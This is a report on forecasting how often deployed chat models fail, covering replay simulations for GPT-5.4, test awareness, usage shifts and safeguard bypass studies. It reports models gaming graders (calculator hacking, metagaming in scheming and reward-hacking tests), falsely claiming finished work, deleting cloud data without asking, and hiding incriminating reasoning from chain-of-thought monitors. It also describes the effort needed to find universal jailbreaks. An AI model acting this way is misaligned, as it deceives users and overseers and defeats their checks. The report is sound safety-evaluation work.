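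The study also compared simulation with OpenAI's challenging prompts, which are difficult cases from past conversations. To turn scores on these prompts into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category, log *q* = α log *x* + β, where *x* is the share of unsafe answers to the prompts and *q* is the rate in real use. Each line was fitted to data from only three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the true rate was 11.4. Simulation scored better in 6 of the 9 categories that have such prompts.

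### Predicting the direction of change

A developer may care less about the exact rate than about whether a behaviour will become more common. The next table gives the observed rates per 100,000 turns for those nine categories across three successive releases, with the change from the previous model in brackets. (Some GPT-5.2 rates differ slightly from those above, which include the half-failure correction.)

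| Behaviour | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 (up 17.9×) | 0.8 (down 2.5×) | 4.6 (up 5.6×) |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 (up 3.9×) | 7.2 (down 1.3×) | 12.3 (up 1.7×) |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 (up 3.3×) | 17.8 (down 2.1×) | 39.0 (up 2.2×) |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 (up 2.2×) | 56.0 (down 1.3×) | 63.4 (up 1.1×) |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 (down 1.8×) | 24.9 (up 1.3×) | 15.9 (down 1.6×) |
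| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 (up 1.5×) | 11.4 (up 1.0×) | 13.7 (up 1.2×) |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 (down 1.3×) | 13.2 (down 1.8×) | 11.4 (down 1.2×) |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 (down 1.3×) | 88.7 (up 1.7×) | 110.2 (up 1.2×) |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 (down 1.0×) | 5.0 (down 1.1×) | 3.7 (down 1.4×) |

The median of these 27 changes is a factor of about 1.5. The largest, a factor of 17.9, starts from a rate of roughly one case in a million turns, so a few more or fewer cases would change it greatly. Fourteen of the rates rose and 13 fell.

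Thirteen of the 27 changes were by a factor of at least 1.5 before rounding. Simulation predicted the direction of 12 of them (92 percent), and the challenging prompts predicted 7 (54 percent). Three of the prompts' six misses were ties for extremism, where no model gave an extremist answer and the prompts therefore predicted neither an increase nor a decrease. Without the ties, the prompts were right 7 times out of 10. Across all 27 changes, simulation was right 20 times and the prompts 16 times.

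Simulation got the direction of only one large change wrong. The replay suggested that disallowed sexual content would become less common with GPT-5.2, but it rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

### Amendments to the registered predictions

Researchers preregister a study by recording their hypotheses and tests before they see the data, so that they cannot adjust them to fit. Williams and colleagues date their first registration to 6 March 2026 and say it preceded the release. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, is dated 5 March, and a forum post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, also gives 5 March as the release date. The discrepancy matters little because the measurement window opened a week later.

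A bigger complication is that the main results come from new forecasts, which the researchers registered on 20 April, after the window had closed, using a more realistic version of the simulation. They first looked at the outcomes on 21 April, so the forecasts were blind, but OpenAI could not have used them to decide whether to release the model. The new forecasts were also not more accurate in every category. For harassment, the system card's original estimate works out at 46.6 per 100,000, the revised one was 36.5, and the observed rate was 63.4.

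After seeing the results, the researchers corrected two mistakes. A programming error had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were. A transcription error had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which weakened the no-change forecast. The outcome at each stage was as follows:

| Predictions | Against no change | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
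| 6 March | better in 11 of 20, *p* = 0.64 | better in 7 of 9, *p* = 0.13 |
| 20 April | better in 12 of 20, *p* = 0.20 | better in 8 of 9, *p* = 0.006 |
| After corrections | better in 11 of 20, *p* = 0.66 | better in 6 of 9, *p* = 0.047 |

Simulation was never significantly better than assuming no change. Its advantage over challenging prompts narrowly remained significant after the corrections, but the researchers do not count it as confirmed because they had already seen the outcome.

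### Looking for new kinds of failure

A forecast for known categories doesn't cover behaviours that nobody has thought to count, so the researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate of about 2.9 per 100,000 turns or more. At that rate, 700,000 conversations should contain about 20 cases, and the chance of seeing fewer than 10 is at most 0.5 percent. If there were up to ten new kinds of behaviour, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5 percent.

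The audit of real conversations found nothing new, as predicted. This result depends on the assumption that the audit detects every behaviour that occurs at least 10 times. The only evidence for this assumption is calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that their audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before release, but the behaviour was common and so fairly easy to find. Even if the assumption holds, a new behaviour just below the threshold could cause nearly 2,900 failures in the example chatbot's year.

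### Why the largest errors occurred

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the real product, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate these causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Here the model and the conversations match real use, so apart from chance, any difference in the failure rate comes from the test environment. Comparing this replay with the one based on GPT-5.2's conversations isolates the effect of the change in conversations. The two ratios multiply to give the full error:

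forecast ÷ observed = (replay of old conversations ÷ replay of new ones) × (replay of new conversations ÷ observed)

The two errors can also cancel. If the older conversations double the forecast rate and an unrealistic environment halves it, the forecast will be exactly right despite both errors.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues found that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The full error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating responses with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT users, a problem they have since fixed.

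Tools are harder to reproduce because a web search returns different pages from one month to the next, and an untested model cannot safely edit real files or send real requests. For coding agents, the researchers had another model simulate the tools' replies, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool replies and read-only network services. A judge model then tried to pick the real continuation from a pair of one real and one simulated, so a perfect imitation would be chosen 50 percent of the time. The judge chose the simulated continuation 49.5 percent of the time when the simulator had all these aids, and 11.6 percent of the time when it had none.

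OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the environment error for a later version of the simulation. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Chance could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but not several of those for misaligned behaviour. To forecast changes, OpenAI now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that any bias they share cancels out.

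The test environment caused most of the largest errors, which is encouraging because engineers can improve an environment more easily than they can predict what users will do. But the error from changed conversations may have been small only because little time had passed. GPT-5.2's conversations dated from 11 December to 31 January and the comparison period was in March, so the factor of 2.5 covers a gap of six to 15 weeks.

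### Do replayed conversations look like tests?

Replay also depends on the model behaving as it would with real users. The researchers checked for evaluation awareness by replaying GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.2 and comparing the results with real use and with conventional tests. They had GPT-5.2 sort the transcripts, and they searched the chain of thought for statements that the model was in an alignment evaluation and for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how graders or overseers will judge the response.

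| Share of responses | Real use | Replay | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript classed as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% | 0.8–29.1% |

Scheming tests give a model a chance to deceive or sabotage, and reward-hacking tests let it cheat for a better score. Some of these averages combine very different results. Over half the scheming responses came from a single test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, and 43.7 percent of those responses mentioned being evaluated. Eight of the 15 scheming tests produced no such mentions.

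Awareness also appeared to affect what the model did. A monitor rated, from 0 to 100, how much metagaming influenced the model's decisions. The average was about 50 for scheming tests and 73 for reward-hacking tests, but less than 0.1 for both real and replayed conversations.

Models showed less test awareness in replay than in real use. According to a reply under the forum post by Williams and colleagues, this is because surprises such as tool errors and unexpected file changes trigger that awareness, and they are less common in a replay without simulated tools. A model might also recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning, which two of the three measures would miss.

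### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to older OpenAI models. The study replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five recent OpenAI models, graded the responses in 19 categories, and compared the resulting rates with those in real use. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95 percent of them were within a factor of about 11. For GPT-5.1, the replay produced calculator hacking at close to its real rate, even though the original conversations predate that behaviour.

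Williams and colleagues directly compare forecasts with later rates for three of the models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 when they used WildChat and 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. Forecasts using WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a behaviour 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Forecast errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connected with agentic work than for the other categories. In agentic work, a model uses tools and carries out tasks in several steps, and the six categories include invented tool results and false claims of finished work. The WildChat sample contains few situations in which such failures could occur, because about two-thirds of its conversations had no more than two user messages and 3 percent were only a greeting.

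Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. Without the chain of thought, it is hard to tell whether the model was uncertain in the first place.

WildChat also gives a rough idea of how the age of test inputs affects forecasts. Forecasts for new models were still somewhat useful for ordinary chat, even though the conversations were two to three years out of date. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of age, because WildChat's users were also different people using a different service.

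### From two weeks to a lifetime

The GPT-5.4 study shows how well a replay predicted the second and third weeks of one model's use, but not whether the same forecast held in the sixth month or over the model's lifetime. If the example chatbot's 100 million turns were spread evenly over the year, two weeks would contain fewer than 4 million of them.

Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates within each deployment of the earlier models and found that the median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between models were larger. Because rates vary from week to week, two weeks of data may catch a behaviour when its rate is unusually high or low.

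The weekly figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI changed its system prompts and made other adjustments while each model was in use, and because a week's sample may contain very few failures. If the 200,000 GPT-5 conversations were spread evenly over their 14 weeks, a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about 1.4 times a week, so its measured rate would vary widely from week to week by chance alone. If the variation is real, it suggests that developers should replay their most recent conversations. The researchers had sampled from a longer period, and now think this may have been a mistake.

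Differences can accumulate over several updates. The rates for the nine disallowed-content categories changed by a median factor of 2.2 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, compared with 1.5 for a single release. Forecasts for GPT-5.4 based on GPT-5's rates would have been wrong by more than a factor of two in five of the nine categories. The rate for help with non-violent wrongdoing fell at every step, while the rate for hate more than tripled, then halved, then doubled.

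A longer series of forecasts and outcomes would show whether these errors are typical, but the next attempt to add to it failed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) published forecasts for that model and warned that the method was still experimental. By the time of GPT-5.6, OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to fairly compare those forecasts with the real rates. The harassment forecast fell from about 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. But when OpenAI ran both models through the new simulation, it found no significant difference in harassment, so most of the apparent improvement probably came from the change in measurement.

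OpenAI roughly checked one later forecast against real internal use. A simulation of coding work inside the company suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When OpenAI monitored real internal use, it saw increases of similar size. But some of the conversations replayed in the simulation came from a near-final version of the same model, which made the forecast easier than one based only on its predecessor.

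Even an unchanged grader may not give comparable results across models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. A grader that relies on the chain of thought to detect deception could therefore record a lower failure rate for Astra even if both models deceived users equally often.

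## What happens when the mix of uses changes?

A replay of last month's conversations reproduces last month's mix of uses. Williams and colleagues therefore describe their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled, and warn against applying them to a product that gains major new abilities. A developer who knows the failure rate for each kind of use can calculate how a change in the mix would affect the overall rate.

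### The overall rate as a weighted sum

Suppose use *k* makes up a share *w*ₖ of all turns and fails at a rate *r*ₖ. The overall failure rate is then

*R* = Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ

Suppose 95 percent of the example chatbot's test turns were ordinary chat, which failed 5 times per 100,000, and 5 percent were agentic work, which failed 105 times per 100,000. The overall rate is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 105 = 10 per 100,000, as in the test. If agentic work then grows to 30 percent of turns, the rate becomes 0.70 × 5 + 0.30 × 105 = 35 per 100,000. A year at the new mix would bring 35,000 failures instead of 10,000.

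The two rates are invented, and the size of the effect depends on the gap between them. If the agentic rate is higher by 100 failures per 100,000, shifting 25 percent of traffic to agentic use adds 25 per 100,000 to the overall rate. A gap of 10 would add only 2.5. The year's total also depends on when the shift happens. If the agentic share climbs steadily from 5 to 30 percent over the year and traffic stays level, the average rate is 22.5 per 100,000, or 22,500 failures.

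The same sum helps to explain a change after the event. With a prime for the later period,

*R*′ − *R* = Σ (*w*′ₖ − *w*ₖ)*r*ₖ + Σ *w*′ₖ(*r*′ₖ − *r*ₖ)

where the sum with the old rates is the effect of the mix, and the sum with the new shares is the effect of changed rates. If the agentic rate also rose from 105 to 150, the overall rate would reach 48.5. The mix would account for 25 points of the rise and the changed rate for 13.5. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) uses a similar split to compare products. On a five-point scale, the model had 0.37 points more autonomy in the coding agent Claude Code than in Claude's chat and Cowork products. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the same tasks, and the rest from a different mix of outputs.

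### Reweighting the test results

A developer can reuse an old test under a new mix of uses by importance weighting, which means weighting each test turn by its kind of use's share of the new mix divided by that kind's share of the test. In the example, an agentic turn counts 0.30/0.05 = 6 times and a chat turn 0.70/0.95 = 0.74 times. On average, the test would have found 4.75 failures in chat and 5.25 in agentic work, so the weighted count of failures is 4.75 × 0.74 + 5.25 × 6 = 35.

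*Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) traces the method to Shimodaira (2000) and Sugiyama et al. (2007). It also describes calibration weighting, a related method from survey statistics that weights a sample to match a few known totals. This suits a developer who knows how traffic divides by language and by tool use, but not how tool use varies by language.

Calculating the weights requires counting what people ask, but not grading the new responses. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for AI agents that operate phone apps, weights each test case by its app's share of recent use divided by that app's share of the test. It also limits how large or small a weight can get, which keeps a few cases from dominating the result but can bias it. In the chatbot example, capping the weights at 3 would lower the estimate from 35 to 22.6.

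Nobody knows the future mix of uses before release. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) addresses the same problem in electricity grids, where the controller's own decisions change the conditions it will face. Its method checks a fresh sample from current conditions. A developer forecasting a chatbot's failure rate has no such sample, but can publish a rate for each of several mixes: 15 per 100,000 if agentic work reaches 10 percent of turns, 25 at 20 percent and 35 at 30 percent.

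Unequal weights also make the estimate less precise. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σ*v*)²/Σ*v*², where *v* is the weight of each turn. In the example, it falls from 100,000 to about 43,000. The weights are squared because a turn with a weight of 6 adds 36 times as much variance as a turn with a weight of 1. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) uses the same squared weights in its calculations for deployment-weighted scores. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) derives a guarantee whose uncertainty term grows in proportion to the largest possible weight.

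For rare failures, even 43,000 is too high, because the failures are concentrated among the few turns with large weights. Applying the formula to the failures alone shows that the ten failures carry about as much information as six equally weighted ones. A new test with 30 percent agentic work would need only about 18,000 turns to estimate the failure rate as precisely.

A developer who expects agentic work to grow should therefore test more of it from the start. This illustration compares two ways to spend 100,000 test turns, with standard errors per 100,000 turns:

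| Test | Error if 5% of use is agentic (rate 10) | Error if 30% is agentic (rate 35) |
|---|---|---|
| 95,000 chat, 5,000 agentic | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| 50,000 chat, 50,000 agentic | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The even split is much better for the future mix and no worse for the present one. For very rare failures, Williams and colleagues similarly suggest sampling more heavily where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for the skew.

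### Uses and outcomes missing from the test

Importance weighting fails if the test left out a kind of use altogether, because calculating the weight then requires dividing by zero. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) illustrates the difference between rare and absent situations with a warning system meant to miss about 5 percent of dangerous cases. After the system was built, the experiment changed how often the robot started in the upper half of a room. If a quarter or half of the original data came from such starts, the miss rate stayed near 5 percent however often the robot later started there. If none did, the miss rate rose as those starts became more common.

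*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a method for putting an upper limit on the chance of a previously unseen failure. Testers run one task after another, updating the limit as they go, and stop once it falls below a chosen threshold. The guarantee accounts for their choice of when to stop. The method can also correct for test tasks being drawn differently from deployment tasks, but only if testers know how they differ. It therefore cannot correct for a use that nobody has thought of yet.

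Outcomes can be missing as well as uses. A developer may have grades only for conversations that an automatic filter flagged, much as a hospital has test results only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) develops an estimate that corrects for both missing outcomes and a changed mix. On records from intensive care units, it came closer to the true error than methods that corrected for only one of these problems. The estimate works when recorded features explain which outcomes are missing.

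### Changes within one kind of use

Suppose agentic work stays at 5 percent of turns, but users hand over longer tasks and its failure rate doubles to 210 per 100,000. The overall rate rises from 10 to 15.25 per 100,000. Reweighting still gives 10, because no share has changed and so every weight equals 1.

Tasks have become longer. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) used a language model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for tasks that a small sample of individual users gave to Codex. The share of users who sent at least one task estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1 percent in December 2025 to 25.6 percent by May 2026. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the value of the typical task, judged against freelance job postings, rose by about 25 percent in seven months. It rose in almost every kind of work, so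 a shift towards more valuable kinds of work cannot fully explain the increase. These analyses did not measure safety failures, but they give good reason to doubt that an old failure rate for "coding" still applies.

Dividing uses more finely, so that short and long tasks have separate failure rates, would help, but it leaves less data in each category. Splitting the example's 5,000 agentic test turns into ten equal groups would leave 500 turns and, on average, about half a failure in each. No practical set of categories would capture everything that affects the failure rate, because Angell and colleagues found that rewording a single request could change its failure probability by orders of magnitude.

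*Available Guardrails* (2026) compares the two kinds of change in systems that answer only when they are likely to be right. One of its datasets, CLINC, contains requests to a virtual assistant, and 6.25 percent of those in the evaluation pool were outside the assistant's scope. When that share rose to 30 percent, only 75.3 percent of the answers given under the old settings were correct. Exact reweighting raised this to 93.5 percent, but the system then answered fewer than half of all requests.

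Reweighting could not help when the correct outcomes changed but the requests stayed the same. With a change of 5 percent, the researchers needed newly labelled examples to restore accuracy to 91.3 percent, and the system answered only about half as many requests as before. With a change of 10 percent, the recalibrated system answered no requests.

### Worst-case bounds

A developer who cannot say which uses will grow can still put an upper bound on the overall failure rate. Two standard bounds need only a measure of how far the new mix of uses differs from the old one. Both assume that the model's chance of failing on a given input stays the same.

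The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in share, *D* = ½ Σ |*w*′ₖ − *w*ₖ|. Since no turn can fail with a probability above 1, moving a fraction *D* of the traffic can add at most *D* to the failure rate:

*R*′ ≤ *R* + *D*

When agentic work rises from 5 to 30 percent, *D* is 0.25 and the upper limit on the failure rate is 25.01 percent of turns. The actual rate in the example is 0.035 percent, about 700 times lower. *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness* (2024) omits the factor of one half, which would double *D*.

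The chi-squared divergence, χ² = Σ (*w*′ₖ − *w*ₖ)²/*w*ₖ, gives a bound that takes account of how rare the failures were in the test:

*R*′ ≤ *R* + √(χ² *R*(1 − *R*))

Here χ² is 1.32 and the limit is 1.16 percent, still 33 times the actual rate. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) derives a related guarantee from another measure of difference, the Hellinger distance. This guarantee requires only the mean and variance of the test losses, so an evaluator can use it without access to the model's internals.

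Both bounds are loose because they allow arrangements of failures that the developer may be able to rule out. If the developer knows that no kind of use has grown more than sixfold as a share of traffic, and that the rate within each kind is unchanged, the overall rate cannot exceed 6 × 10 = 60 per 100,000. In that worst case, all the original failures came from agentic work.

Suppose that 5 percent of traffic is a new use absent from the test. The total variation bound allows the overall failure rate to rise by up to 5 percentage points from a baseline of 0.01 percent. Over 100 million turns, that could mean about 5 million failures instead of 10,000. Better mathematics cannot lower this limit, because the model might fail on every request of the new kind.

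The chi-squared bound gives no limit here because it divides by the new use's share of the test. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) similarly reports that its chi-squared bound becomes useless when one of the probabilities is very small, while its total variation bound does not. In the chatbot example, the chi-squared bound gives the worse limit if fewer than about 10 of the 100,000 test turns involved the new use.

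A small test of the new use helps far more than a better bound. By the rule of three, 3,000 turns without a failure would put the new use's failure rate below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. If the new use made up 5 percent of traffic, it could then add at most 5 failures per 100,000 turns overall, compared with up to 5,000 if nobody had tested it.

In practice, a developer also has to estimate how different the new traffic is. This is easy with a few known categories, but *ODD* (2025) notes that divergences between full distributions of inputs are generally hard to estimate, which makes such bounds difficult to use. A small distance also limits only the average rate, not the extremes. In Schwarzer and Niekum's proof of this, the more dangerous inputs would make up only two of the chatbot's 100 million turns.

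### Thirty-four months underground

Few studies have retested an unchanged model after years. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) did so in a former silver mine in Germany. Its models locate a person from small distortions in the Earth's magnetic field, which a smartphone records as the person walks. The models chose among 95 location classes, mostly 25-metre stretches of tunnel combined with a walking direction. After 34 months, the researchers tested them on two new walks, using a phone released after training and a person whose recordings they had kept out of the training data.

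The score was the share of correct predictions for each class, averaged over all classes. For the most successful type of input, the median over 63 training runs fell from 0.656 to 0.187, a loss of 47 percentage points. The researchers divided the loss into three parts:

- Lost classes account for 23.5 points. Only 42 of the 95 classes were still accessible, and the score counts the other 53 as zero.
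- Blurred boundaries account for up to 21.4 points. The original markers were gone, and the researchers had to reconstruct their positions from plans and landmarks. This is how much the score recovers if a prediction of the neighbouring stretch counts as correct.
- The remaining 2.1 points are the lowest estimate of genuine change in the magnetic signals.

The lenient scoring also accepts real mistakes, and random guessing would produce about half the gain. The genuine change would be 23.4 points if the markers caused none of the boundary errors. Platte and colleagues consider only this upper limit defensible, and even that may include an effect of the new phone.

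In the original tests, the median score across 112 model configurations was 0.992 when training and test data came from the same recordings. It was 0.532 with a new phone and a new person, even without a long gap between the recordings. The unrepresentative test therefore overstated performance by more than the most pessimistic estimate of the loss from 34 months of ageing.

Older evidence supports the same conclusion. Platte and colleagues cite a WiFi positioning dataset that other researchers collected over 15 months to study ageing signals, and WILDS, a benchmark of ten datasets. On WILDS, accuracy was consistently lower at new sites, on new devices or at later times than on tests that resembled the training data. These losses are in ordinary accuracy, so their size is little guide to rare failures in a chatbot. The same method of accounting still applies, and a developer who sees a failure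 rate change should check whether the list of uses or the grading has changed before blaming the model.

### How uses of language models have shifted

Something similar to the mine's lost classes happened on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), the ten most common tasks made up 19 percent of conversations in February 2026, down from 24 percent, partly because coding moved to the company's programming interface. A developer who monitored only the chat service would see coding failures decline even if they had just moved elsewhere. Claude Code also splits a job into many small calls, so the same work may produce more turns after it moves.

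Some shifts in use take only hours. Anthropic's June report found that personal use rose from about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and dropped sharply on the 16th. An evaluation that sampled only a few weekdays in May would miss both peaks. Such cycles may explain part of the week-to-week variation in ChatGPT's failure rates.

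Over longer periods, the largest measured shifts have been towards programming and agentic work. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, which passes requests to models from many companies. Programming grew from about 11 percent of tokens (the units of text that models process) in early 2025 to over 50 percent by November. The starting figure is uncertain because OpenRouter began tagging requests consistently only in May. Token shares also exaggerate the change in the share of requests, because programming requests were three to four times as long as general ones. Half the tokens would correspond to only about 20 to 25 percent of requests.

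Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. By 11 June, Codex produced 16.5 percent of individual customers' output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT, 63.3 percent of organisations' and 99.8 percent of OpenAI staff's. Johnston and colleagues found that in OpenAI departments such as legal and recruiting, the share rose from roughly 20 to 75 percent within a month. OpenAI trained its staff to use Codex and did not limit their usage, so other companies will probably move more slowly. Still, the example's rise from 5 to 30 percent in a year is modest by comparison.

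In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed Microsoft's Bing Copilot for six months in 2024, using about 1,000 randomly chosen conversations a day. Simple fact look-ups fell from 62.4 to 49.2 percent of tasks, while writing text rose from 6.1 to 11.6 percent and more complex research from 12.7 to 19.2 percent. They also tracked nearly 12,000 individual users, most of whom kept their habits. The overall shift came mainly from new users who wanted different things than earlier users did, so a developer who followed only a fixed group of early users would have missed most of it.

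## How do users' adaptations change the failure rate?

Users adapt to the particular model they are using, whereas some other changes in usage, such as the April peak in tax questions, happen whichever chatbot people use. A developer therefore cannot collect the messages that result from adaptation until the model is released. Replaying old conversations does not solve the problem, because those users had adapted to an earlier model. When Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.4's failure rates, for example, they used the messages of people who had adapted to GPT-5.2.

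### Predictions that change their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this kind of feedback a general mathematical form. One of their examples is a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In their framework, the data come from a distribution *D*(θ) that depends on θ, the settings of the model in use. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

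PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ)

If the loss ℓ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, this is the failure rate in real use. A replay before release instead measures the new model's loss on data drawn from *D*(θ_old). In this framework only the model changes the data, so the difference between the two is the effect of users' adaptation.

Developers often respond to changing data by retraining. A model θ* is a stable point if it has the lowest average loss, among all possible models, on data drawn from *D*(θ*). Retraining on its own data would give the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a single stable point under these conditions:

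- Changing the settings by a distance *d* shifts the data by at most ε*d*. (They measure the shift by how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.)
- The slope of the loss changes by at most β per unit of change in the settings or the data.
- The loss curves upwards in the settings by at least γ everywhere, which mathematicians call strong convexity.
- ε is less than γ/β.

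Each round of retraining then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If users react too strongly, or the loss lacks either property, retraining may never converge.

Suppose the developer of the example chatbot resets a filter every month based on the number of attempts to get past it in the previous month. More attempts lead to a stricter filter, which makes blocked users try again more often. With a filter set for no attempts, users would make 60 attempts per 100,000 turns, and each attempt the filter is set for adds another 0.5. The monthly count then goes from 60 to 90, 105 and 112.5, and settles at 120. If each attempt added another 1.2, the count would go from 60 to 132 and 218 and keep growing. With squared error as the loss, β equals γ, so the boundary between settling and growing is ε = 1.

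A stable point may not be safe. At 120 attempts, the developer has no reason to reset the filter, even if many of the attempts succeed. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) includes an example where retraining converges to the settings with the highest performative risk.

The theorem also offers no guarantee for a language model, whose loss is not strongly convex in its settings. A more serious limit for forecasting is that *D*(θ) stays fixed over time, so the same model must lead to the same data in its first week and its fortieth. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) relaxed this by letting people's response depend on the current state of the population as well as on the model, so some groups can learn faster than others. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the long-run loss in this version as the loss on the distribution that the data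 approach when the same model stays in use. A short test can at best measure the start of that change. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) lets the data depend on every model released so far, which is closer to the situation of a company whose users bring habits from older versions.

### People who look for failures

Some users want the model to fail. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models such people as players in a game. A "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting inputs, and a "Contestant" who knows the rule may change an input to get it accepted. For example, if a school admitted children partly by the number of books at home, parents could buy books just to raise the count. The Contestant makes the change only if acceptance is worth more than the effort or expense. With a chatbot, the safety filter is the Jury,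 and a user who rewords a forbidden request to get it past the filter is the Contestant.

Perdomo and colleagues showed that this game, strategic classification, is a special case of performative prediction. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), performative prediction assumes the data respond smoothly, while strategic classification starts from what people want. The game is useful for forecasting failures because it makes explicit the effort or money users need to adapt, which researchers have measured. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading models released six months apart for universal bypasses, methods that work across many kinds of forbidden request. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that finding one for biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert time on one model and over 7 hours on the later one.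 *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measured the cost in money and found that it differed more than a hundredfold between four leading models. For two of them, the testers found no universal bypass below an estimated $14,000.

This is the effort needed to discover a bypass, and only one person has to make it. AISI needed 10 minutes for the weaker model because the method was already public. Anthropic accounts for this in a draft scale for rating the severity of bypasses in cybersecurity. A technique that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

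Suppose someone posts a prompt that makes the example chatbot fail 20 percent of the time, and users come to include it in 0.1 percent of all turns. The prompt adds 0.001 × 0.20 = 0.0002, or 20 failures per 100,000 turns. The remaining turns contribute 9.99, so the rate rises from 10 to about 30. A full year at that rate would bring 30,000 failures instead of 10,000. If the developer detected and blocked the prompt after a month, the prompt would add only about 1,700 failures.

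If only one turn in a million used the prompt before anyone shared it, the original test of 100,000 turns most likely missed it, and reweighting cannot correct for that. Users then copied the prompt, which made it a thousand times more common.

### How long safeguards have withstood public testing

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the best-documented public test of a safeguard. The classifiers are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. They are trained on artificial examples written from a list of allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic invited people to find a single method that would get detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions, first with a prototype and later with a revised version that refused fewer harmless requests.

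| | Prototype | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Duration | two months | seven days |
| Estimated effort | over 3,000 hours | about 3,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Universal bypasses | none | one, plus a borderline case |

For the first five days, no participant got the revised version to answer all eight questions. On the sixth and seventh days, four did, though only one used a method that Anthropic judged universal.

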